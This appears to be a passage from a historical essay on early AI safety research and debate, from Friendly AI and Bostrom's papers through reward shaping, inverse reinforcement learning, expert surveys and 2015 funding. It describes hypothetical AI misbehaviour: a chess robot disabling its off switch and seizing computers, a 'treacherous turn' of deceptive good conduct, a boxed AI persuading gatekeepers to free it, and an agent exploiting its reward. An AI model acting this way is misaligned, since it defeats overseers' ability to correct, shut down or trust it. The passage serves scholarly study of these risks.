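The bigger weakness was that nobody could test the proposal. It described how an AI should think about its goals but included no program that did so, and no AI of 2001 had a concept of "what my programmers really meant". Burden notes that Yudkowsky now considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

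*Creating Friendly AI* also argues that faster computers make AI easier to build, because programmers can replace insight with brute force, but do not make it easier to give an AI good goals. The longer people wait, the less skill they need to build a dangerous AI, so Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly one soon after AI became feasible. He opposed regulation because he trusted the most capable researchers more than a committee. He also expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the project's programming effort. MIRI, which was optimistic about the problem early on, now thinks it very unlikely that alignment research will succeed in time.

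In 2004 he turned to what a Friendly AI should aim for. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that it act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. He left open how much agreement was enough. (He joked that the text would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that it had taken two days.)

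Yudkowsky's only experiments from these years used people. Many readers doubted Vinge's argument that a confined AI could talk its way out, so Yudkowsky played the AI in typed conversations with volunteers who were determined not to release it. He won twice in 2002 and once in August 2005, and later reported two losses. He kept the conversations secret, so the results show little more than that some determined people can be persuaded.

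### Bostrom's case for caution

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, put similar concerns into academic papers, starting with the question of when superhuman AI might arrive. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), he estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. If computers kept improving at their usual rate, they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He concluded that there was a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century. He later explained that he thought this less than 50% likely, but likely enough to take seriously.

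In *Existential Risks* (2002), he then distinguished between recoverable disasters and existential ones, which nobody can learn to manage by trial and error. He listed eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

Nick Bostrom explained in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) why an AI's intelligence would not protect people from a bad goal. He imagined a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth, and then more of space, into paperclip factories. It understands that people would object, but that gives it no reason to stop, because skill at achieving a goal does not determine what the goal is. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner in a similar way, but Wiener's machine did not understand that anyone would object.

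The last step was to weigh the risk against the benefits of going fast. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if civilisation could last for a billion years, raising the probability that it does by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. No realistic delay comes close to that. The argument depends on counting the lives of people who do not exist yet. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who cares only about people alive now has much more reason to hurry, since a superintelligence might cure those people's diseases before they die.

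Even so, Bostrom was not asking AI researchers to stop, and he saw a reason to develop superintelligence sooner. Like Yudkowsky, he also feared nanotechnology, and he thought a well-designed superintelligence could protect people from it. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it and then survive superintelligence as well. This argument depended on a technology that has still not arrived.

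Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It was the first lasting group at a major university to work on the subject, but its early work also covered human enhancement and other risks, so it added few people to AI in its first years. That year the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which reached many more readers. He expected a computer to pass as human in conversation by 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045, and was mostly delighted by the prospect.

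Such confidence made the subject harder to take seriously. The astronomer Martin Rees thought civilisation had only even odds of surviving the century, but Burden quotes him in 2003 as placing Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and comparing belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Meanwhile, machine learning researchers were running into small versions of the paperclip problem. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program, usually called an agent, tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward, a number that the programmer supplies.

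In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, in Copenhagen, taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal may never find it, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on one half of each circle and losing nothing on the other.

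Programmers call such extra rewards shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when shaping is safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Give every state s of the world a score Φ(s), for instance a higher score the closer the bicycle is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this bonus to its ordinary reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

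Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. The bonuses for a whole run therefore add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term. If the scores stay within fixed limits, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on where the agent starts, so the bonus changes the total for every course of action by the same amount and doesn't affect which one is best.

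Suppose the bicycle alternates between a far point with a score of 0 and a near point with a score of 10, and γ is 0.9. Riding in earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Riding back out earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which counts as −9 because it comes one step later. The full circle therefore earns nothing, whereas it earned something on every lap under the original reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best behaviour in at least one environment. Only bonuses of this form are therefore safe for a programmer who does not know the environment well.

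The theorem prevents a careless hint from changing which behaviour is best under the programmer's original reward, but it doesn't correct that reward if it is wrong. A paperclip maximiser with perfect shaping would still make paperclips, and might learn to do so faster. The theorem also concerns only the best possible behaviour, which an agent with limited time may never find. But it is more general than Weld and Etzioni's safety rules because it makes no assumption about how the agent learns. It therefore holds for a large neural network as well as for the small programs of 1999.

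### Working out a goal from behaviour

If the right reward is difficult to write down, a machine might learn it by watching someone who already knows what to do. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) expressed this idea mathematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best behaviour under a given reward, while the inverse problem assumes that the observed behaviour is the best possible and looks for the reward that would make it so.

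Let Q(s, a) be the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual. If π(s) is the action the person actually takes, a reward fits the behaviour when

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

Unfortunately, a great many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, since someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. A reward that passes will still pass if it is doubled everywhere or if a shaping bonus is added. By the 1999 theorem, the bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot detect it.

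Other ambiguities matter more in practice. If a man passes a bakery every morning on the way to his office, he may be going for the bread or for the job. He would take the same route for either goal until the bakery moved, so a robot that guessed the wrong goal would seem well behaved until then.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring rewards under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin, and by penalising large rewards to keep the answer simple. On small test problems, such as crossing a grid of 25 squares, they recovered rewards close to the true ones. But these preferences are only rules of thumb, and human values may not be simple.

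Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a way around part of the difficulty in 2004. Their program recorded how often certain things happened while someone drove in a simulator, such as collisions or time spent in each lane. It then learned to drive so that they happened equally often. If the driver's real goal is a weighted sum of those things, the program does about as well as the driver whatever the weights are, so nobody has to identify them. When one demonstrator hit as many cars as possible, the program learned to do the same. The method does what the person intends, but there is no guarantee about things the programmer forgot to record.

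None of these researchers was trying to prevent extinction. Ng and Russell wanted to explain how animals and people behave, and to save programmers from writing rewards by hand. But the question they asked in 2000 was close to the one Yudkowsky asked in 2001. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat what its programmers said as evidence about an unknown goal, and Ng and Russell had begun to show how a program could get such evidence from what people do. Nobody seems to have combined the two ideas until the following decade.

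### What the forecasts implied

In 2005 forecasts still disagreed by half a century or more:

| Source | What it forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1997 | Computers as powerful as a brain | Between 2004 and 2024 |
| Hans Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI | By 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer that passes as human in conversation | 2029 |
| William Bainbridge's survey, 2005 | Machines equivalent to a human brain | 2085 (median) |
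| Poll at a Dartmouth College conference, 2006 | Computers that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years (41%) or never (41%) |

The early dates came from people who projected trends in hardware, and most of the late ones came from polling groups of researchers. A trend in computing power can show when computers will be powerful enough, but not when anyone will know what software to run on them. The researchers knew how hard the remaining problems were, but few of them had any practice in forecasting. "Every aspect" of human intelligence is also a stricter standard than AGI needs to meet.

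Kurzweil's predicted date for conversation looks very good now, but someone in 2005 had no strong reason to prefer it to 2085 and should have taken both seriously. Even in the sceptical Dartmouth poll, 18% expected success within fifty years. The rough calculation used for 1995 again gives a chance of about 8% for the thirty years after 2005. Anyone who gave some weight to the hardware trends would have gone higher, perhaps to 10% or 20%.

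Such odds were high enough to justify preparing, but most of the probability lay beyond 2035. By Ord's reasoning, a planner should have put most of the effort into training people and choosing a direction, and only a little into direct research.

### Too isolated, or too early?

Little came of these years, perhaps because the people who worried about AI were cut off from the people who could build it. They met on futurist mailing lists and at transhumanist conferences. They planned to design their own AI rather than make other people's safer, so they had little need to study what others were building. As late as 2013, a participant in a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013) said that the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The institute wanted an architecture with safety built in from the beginning, which was reasonable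 but meant preparing for a different AI from the one it thought most likely to arrive.

In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss something important. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a careful team would lose the race. Another reader answered that there is no point in finishing first if the result is a disaster. That reader was right that a careful team shouldn't give up safety to win, but didn't explain how to stop a careless team from building AGI first.

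Closer contact could be productive. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines learn to value human happiness, which they could recognise from people's faces and voices. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard's idea was specific enough to criticise, and a student could have built a small version to see who was right.

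The opposing view is that isolation did very little harm, because machine learning in 2005 had almost nothing to offer. Most of it consisted of fitting models to fixed datasets for tasks such as filtering spam. Neural networks were out of fashion. No program could hold a sensible conversation, so nobody could have studied whether an AI would deceive its users or behave differently when it suspected it was being tested. Researchers who set out to align AGI would have had to guess what it would look like, and the institute's experience suggests they would have guessed wrong.

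This is true of much of today's alignment research, but not all of it. Researchers didn't need a large model to see the bicycle program exploit its reward, or to find that an accurate program can learn something dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s project in which a team trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave asthmatic patients intensive care, but a doctor who relied on it might have sent those patients home. The most accurate program was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same rule, or a worse one, without anyone being able to see it.

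By 2005, machine learning had at least three problems that a student could work on with an ordinary computer: agents that exploit flaws in their rewards, goals that cannot be determined from behaviour alone, and models whose reasoning nobody can read. All three remained problems after the field moved to deep learning. Isolation was the more serious of the two obstacles, at least for a small group.

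### Ten more researchers, or a hundred

Ten more researchers would have cost roughly $1 million a year, about fourteen times what the institute spent on its programmes. Two or three of them, placed in machine learning departments, could have collected cases like the bicycle and looked for what they had in common. Others could have combined inverse reinforcement learning with Yudkowsky's uncertain goals, and tested on a small grid whether an agent unsure of its goal lets someone correct it. One could have run a proper survey of what AI researchers expected.

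The main benefit of starting in 2005 would have been the people it trained. A doctoral student who began that year would have finished around 2010, two years before neural networks started to win image recognition competitions. Someone with a respectable record in machine learning and a decade's thought about safety would have been valuable in 2015, when AI researchers began to listen. A student who began in 1995 would have had to stay interested for twenty years instead of ten.

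A hundred researchers would have had the same opportunities but more trouble using them. Students need supervisors, and hardly any professors cared about the problem. If ten had agreed to help and each had taken three students, seventy people would have been left without a supervisor. Some would have relabelled their ordinary research as safety work to get the money. Others might have joined the institute's own attempt to build an AI, which could have been dangerous if it had succeeded and would otherwise have wasted their time.

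It made more sense to begin with ten people in 2005, and expand to perhaps thirty by 2010 if the first results were interesting, than to begin with a hundred. There is a good argument for the larger number, since at 10% growth a year ten people become 67 by 2025 and a hundred become 670. But that growth depends on newcomers finding good problems and good teachers, and a field that starts with too few of either may shrink instead.

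The institute could not have paid for this in 2005, but the AI field's usual funders could easily have done so. DARPA's prize for one desert race would have supported the ten people for two years.

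## 2015: the subject enters mainstream AI research

In 2006 the people who worried about AI had little contact with the people building it. By 2017 the founders of DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, had signed a public letter calling for safety research, and several universities and companies were doing that research. The change came partly from better arguments and partly because AI had begun to work.

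### Why a chess robot would guard its off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers counteract this. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

Suppose the robot plays one game of chess an hour and could run for another 1,000 hours, but its owner plans to switch it off after 10. If it cooperates, it will play 10 games. If it first spends 2 hours disabling the switch, it will play 998. If it then spends 8 hours taking over a second computer, so that it can play two games at once, it will play 1,980. Survival and computers serve the robot's goal only as ways to play more chess, but they would help with almost any other goal too.

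Omohundro expected simple safeguards to fail. Programmers might give the robot an aversion to changing its own code, but if new code would let it play more chess, it could build a second program to run that code instead. It would also protect its goal from change, much as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions to this. For example, an AI with enemies might add a desire for revenge to its goals and tell them about it to deter them.

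The argument about shutdown and resources does not depend on how an AI works, so it is a good example of early work that deep learning could not make obsolete. Omohundro said it applied to neural networks as much as to theorem provers.

How much a robot gains from guarding the switch does depend on its goal. A robot that has to win one game today gains nothing from 1,000 extra hours. It still gains a little from guarding the switch, since someone might interrupt the game, but perhaps too little to be worth the trouble. The robot also has to know that the switch exists and have a stable goal, which a system that learns from examples may not have. The AI researcher Mark Waser objected in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. That is plausible among agents who need each other's cooperation, but much less so when one is far more powerful than the rest.

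### Experts who were comfortable

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, began its own study in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel that talked by email and phone for several months. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009, partly to echo the biologists' meeting there in 1975. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. They included Andrew Ng, who had worked with Russell on learning goals from behaviour, and Oren Etzioni, who had written the "call to arms" of 1994, but not Hinton, Bengio or LeCun.

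Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel doubted there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. The panel saw more value in work on privacy, criminal uses of AI, legal liability and programs that can explain their reasoning. But it also wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, which would also have helped with existential risk.

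The panel also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Yet some members wanted technical research into how likely an intelligence explosion was. If that question still needed research, the panel did not know enough to tell the public the answer. Its interim report offered little support for the scientists' comfort beyond the field's steady progress, which some of them found disappointing.

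The study had a lasting result. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the long-running Stanford project of that name back to the panel. But in 2009, an outsider wondering whether experts had good answers to Yudkowsky or Omohundro would have concluded that they did.

### Karnofsky's refusal and change of mind

Holden Karnofsky was one such outsider. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do a lot of good per dollar, and supporters of the Singularity Institute kept asking him to assess it. In 2012 he explained why he would not recommend it.

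He doubted that anyone could safely launch an all-powerful AI on the strength of an untested theory. Even if 100 of the world's ablest people had checked the proof that its goals were Friendly, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, an AGI that works as a "tool" that displays its conclusions rather than as an "agent" that acts on them. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but doesn't drive the car. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant, and he compared some of its work to trying to design Facebook before the internet.

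He also did not trust the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and rarely tested its own abilities. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing.

Karnofsky's doubts about untested theory have held up well. The distinction between tools and agents has offered little protection, because developers soon let their question-answering systems act as well, which made them more useful. Although he rejected one institute, he called reducing the risk of extinction a promising cause and suggested that donors set money aside for better organisations. In 2012, though, there were very few other organisations to support.

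Within three years he had changed his mind, for reasons he gave in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if they did not endorse the institute's arguments, they must have strong objections. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and got the impression that most of their colleagues had no such objections but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. He also learned that the reasoning of deep learning systems is hard to inspect, and that agents might be easier to build than tools.

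Karnofsky does not think he was being stubborn or illogical, and says it took new evidence to change his mind. That is fair with regard to deep learning. But his most important discovery was that experts had no strong objections to the arguments, and he could probably have learned this in 2008 by asking a dozen AI researchers.

### A book, a conference and $7 million

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the main arguments together, including Omohundro's. It also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, so that people won't correct it, and pursues its real goal once nobody can stop it. If that can happen, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and engineers can't count on having the small failures that Hanson expects them to learn from.

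Some AI researchers dismissed the book as philosophy, but it had influential readers, including Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Russell had started to speak publicly about the problem in 2013. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book because its message was close to the institute's, and the book's reception helped change his mind.

The physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies. In January 2015 it held a conference that brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and people who worried about AI risk. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the three founders of DeepMind among the organisers, along with Russell, Norvig, Horvitz and Selman. No journalists attended. Bostrom and Musk spoke at a session on the intelligence explosion, and its panel included Vinge,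 Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

*Intelligence Explosion*, Selman's slides for that session, described how opinion had changed since the AAAI panel he had co-chaired. In 2009 the general feeling was that the matter was not very urgent. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. By his account, even the car that won the 2005 desert race had driven "blind". Selman also noted that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. Researchers still disagreed about what to do. He thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder than restricting DNA experiments had been in 1975, because so many ordinary products relied on it.

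An open letter followed on 11 January. More than 70 researchers had already signed, including the president of AAAI and all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which almost anyone could support. It did not say that AI might cause human extinction, and Karnofsky did not take it as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

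Musk then gave $10 million for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants lasting up to three years and totalling about $7 million. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for later. The winners included three projects on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, one at MIRI on aligning superintelligent systems, and one by Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, on how an AI can act cautiously in situations its designers did not foresee. About £1 million went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge project on policy and technical research.

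Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It also noticed that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out after the organisers advised finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Grants that small may not have been worth the effort. Deep learning, the most important development in AI, was under-represented among the winners.

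These sums were large for work on AI risk but tiny for AI research as a whole. The year before, Google had bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. Money for safety grew quickly afterwards. *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, a laboratory founded at the end of 2015, and $3.75 million to MIRI.

### What AI researchers expected

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the survey that Ord relied on in 2014. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups when there would be an even chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues put similar questions to people who had presented work at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015.

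| Group | Replies | Median or combined date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 |
| All four groups | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21.5%) | Early 2060s |

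Two thirds of the replies to Müller and Bostrom came from conferences that attract people interested in AGI, so 2050 is a better guide to mainstream opinion than 2040. The 2016 sample was larger and more typical, but its date is for a harder test, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answers also changed with the question. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation, the date moved to the late 2130s. Such answers can't support a precise date, but they show that few researchers had grounds for ruling out AGI within a few decades. In reply to the question about tasks, respondents gave a 10% chance within about ten years.

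In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. About 70% thought the alignment problem, as Russell described it, was at least moderately important. Yet 63% said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only 8% said it was more valuable.

A researcher can hold both views without contradiction. The 5% applies if such machines exist some day, however distant, and is not an estimate of whether anyone can reduce the danger now. Someone who agrees with Ord about nearsightedness could think the problem very important and still want to leave it until later. Some researchers may have taken "valuable" to mean scientifically interesting. Others may have wanted someone else to do the work, since 47% thought society should give AI safety research more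 priority than it did.

Whether they should have held both views depends on how useful early work is. Suppose 1,000 researchers working for ten years could reduce a 5% chance of extinction to 4.95%. With 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, that would save 3.7 million lives on average, or 370 per researcher per year. If nearsightedness wastes nine tenths of the effort, as Ord guessed it might, the figure is still 37, and few machine learning projects save that many. The size of the reduction is invented, and one a hundred times smaller would also be reasonable. But a respondent who believed the 5% could rank the problem below most others in the field only if they thought early work was almost worthless, not just less useful than later work.

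### Was it too early to worry?

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison suggests a problem that is distant, gradual and easy to notice in time. Russell later offered a different comparison, in which humanity is already working to move everyone to Mars and nobody has asked what they will breathe. His version fits better because Ng's colleagues were trying to build highly capable AI, whereas nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars.

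In 2016 Etzioni asked 193 AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and had chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom had not claimed in his book that superintelligence was near either, and nobody ignores climate change because its worst effects are decades away. Dafoe and Russell cited the earlier survey, in which more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level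 AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only 29 of those researchers had replied and "bad" includes outcomes far milder than extinction. But Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, since a forecast of more than 25 years does not show that a danger is small or that preparation can wait.

Anyone who waits also needs a signal to start, and in 2017 Yudkowsky argued that no clear one would come. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. In his view, a fire alarm works because once it rings, everyone knows they can leave without looking foolish. He thought every sign of approaching AGI would be open to dispute,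 as the smoke was, so none would serve as an alarm.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he flew. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one chose Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to interpret. Selman had shown an example in Puerto Rico: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A reader knows at once that "it" is the table. At the time, programs got 50% to 60% of these right, and the researcher was confident that they would not reach 80% in two years. Within months one reached about 70%, and by 2019 the best reached 90%.

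Yudkowsky's argument is convincing against anyone who plans to wait for an unmistakable sign, but it doesn't settle when to start. If the evidence looks the same two years before AGI as it does fifty years before, the argument would have worked just as well in 1955. His prediction was also too strong. The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 made it acceptable to talk about the danger, even though people still disagreed about how close AGI was. A year later, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain.

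### Why researchers stayed away

In *Facing AI extinction* (*New Scientist*, 2023), David Krueger offered an explanation of why most AI researchers had not worried about existential risk. Before 2012 he had known the arguments that AI might seek power and resist shutdown, but had assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. In his account, most researchers had stopped asking Russell and Norvig's question, "What if you succeed?", after repeated disappointments, and worked on narrower tasks, such as driving a car. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, often without knowing the arguments themselves.

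Krueger, as a newcomer to the field, and Karnofsky, as a donor, had both mistaken other people's calm for evidence that there was little to worry about, much as the students in the smoke-filled room did. Russell had co-written the standard textbook, but his support had less effect than one might expect because younger researchers associated him with the older kind of AI that deep learning was replacing.

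Two leaders of deep learning publicly changed their minds in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but after seeing what large language models could do, he said it might take 5 to 20. He had also come to think that digital minds have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of a network can each learn something different and share it instantly. Yoshua Bengio had at first dismissed the danger and later said that a few people should study it. Because of ChatGPT, he came to think that human-level AI might take years or decades, rather than the decades or centuries he had expected. He admitted that he had known the arguments for some time and had avoided thinking about them, partly because it was painful to think that his life's work could be harmful. He told the BBC that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how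 fast AI would develop.

Much of this evidence was not available in 2015, when no program could hold a good conversation. But it had always been possible to copy a neural network, and Bengio's account suggests that he could have taken the arguments seriously sooner. Both men lacked a reason to expect AGI in their lifetimes, though survey respondents had already given that a substantial chance.

### The work that few people did

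*Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* complained that nobody had prepared to persuade the wider public. People who had been active before 2020 replied that there were very few of them, that most were computer scientists with no talent for publicity, and that any list of policies would have gone out of date every couple of years. Many had also expected a sudden takeover, which would leave no time for public debate.

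They had done some policy work. Jason Matheny helped lead the group that wrote the American government's AI research strategy in 2016, and later founded a policy centre in Washington that opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. One participant thought the years of groundwork explained why newspapers and politicians took the subject seriously in 2023. Another had expected support to build gradually, and said he would have wanted bigger demands ready in advance if he had foreseen such a sudden change. Open Philanthropy had been wary too, and listed counterproductive regulation among the risks of its 2015 grant.

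That caution made sense for detailed laws, since nobody in 2015 could have written good rules for chatbots. It was a weaker reason not to train officials or work out how a government would learn that a company was building something dangerous, because such preparation would have cost little and gone out of date slowly.

People who feared extinction seldom considered slowing AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) listed the reasons she had heard for this. Careful companies might lose the race to reckless ones, worldwide agreement seemed impossible, and many safety researchers had friends in AI companies whose goodwill they needed. Some people hoped that AI would cure diseases in time to save their own lives. Others associated the idea of slowing down with sabotage and stopped thinking about it.

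Grace found it odd that people would try to design a perfectly safe superintelligence yet consider it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, including human cloning and some medical research. She added that slowing AI could be as modest as moving money to safer projects or agreeing on when to pause.

Her examples show that restraint is possible, but most are easier cases. Drug regulators already have the power to stop a trial, and nobody would make a fortune by cloning a person. Judging by earlier technologies, conditions in 2015 were partly suited to restraint. Few laboratories led the field, and the heads of one of the most important attended the Puerto Rico conference. But nobody could name a dangerous experiment for them to stop. They could at least have discussed which results would make them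 pause, since agreeing would have been easier before they had billions of dollars at stake.

### How far the case for waiting had weakened

By 2015, AGI was more likely to arrive within thirty years than it had been in 2005, and researchers had a better idea of what it might look like.

In 2005, a reasonable estimate of the chance of human-level AI within thirty years was 10% to 20%. The surveys of 2012 to 2016 supported roughly 30% to 50%, nearly three times as high. It had also become easier to guess which kind of system to study, though that change is harder to measure. In 2012 a neural network had won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and by early 2015 DeepMind had a single learning program that could play dozens of Atari games. If a safety researcher choosing a technical project in 2005 had one chance in ten of studying the right kind of system, and someone who bet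 on deep learning in 2015 had one in four, then the two changes together made direct research about seven times as valuable as it had been ten years earlier. Other reasonable guesses give anywhere from three to fifteen times.

This greatly weakened the case for waiting but did not remove it. Nobody had a language model worth testing for deception, and the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, dates from 2017. Training people was still a better investment on average than direct research, because a trained group could grow. But a sensible programme in 2015 would have included a lot of direct research, which had been hard to justify at any scale in 1995.

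A tenfold larger version of the 2015 grants would have cost about $70 million over three years. It might have looked like this:

| Use | Cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deep learning groups, $1.5 million each | $30 million | Grants big enough to attract the laboratories that dropped out |
| 150 doctoral students, $60,000 a year each | $27 million | Trained researchers by about 2021 |
| 15 policy specialists, about $180,000 a year each | $8 million | Plans and contacts ready before the public took notice |
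| Regular surveys and tests of AI progress | $5 million | Earlier warning that forecasts were too slow |

Finding supervisors would have been much easier than in 2005, because nearly 300 teams had just applied for funding. The students would have finished about a year before ChatGPT, with experience of the methods behind it. Some would have chosen topics that led nowhere, and AI companies would have hired others to make their products more capable. Even if only a third had stayed in safety research, 50 trained people would have been a large addition to a still very small field.

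The money was available, as Open Philanthropy's grants over the next four years show, but good ideas were scarcer. Open Philanthropy thought the 2015 applications were strong overall, but found significantly fewer outstanding ones than it had expected from the organisers' estimate. With ten times the money, the organisers could have attracted better proposals by offering larger grants and more time to prepare them. A hundred times as much would probably have gone mostly to ordinary AI research under a new name.

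## Which early safety research is used today

In 2015 safety research lacked good ideas more than it lacked money. One idea it did have was to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which companies now do in making almost every chatbot. Other early work led to theorems that no chatbot relies on, or to warnings that researchers have only recently been able to test.

### Training an AI on human judgements

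In 2000 a program called Cobot began learning from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Cobot could do nine things unprompted, such as change the subject or introduce two people. Anyone present could reward or punish it, for instance by typing a command to hug or spank it. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months, about one for every 20 actions. The program learned what its most dedicated trainers liked, but its average reward fell because some people got bored with it and satisfied users stopped responding. A company that judges a chatbot by how often users click "thumbs up" faces the same difficulty.

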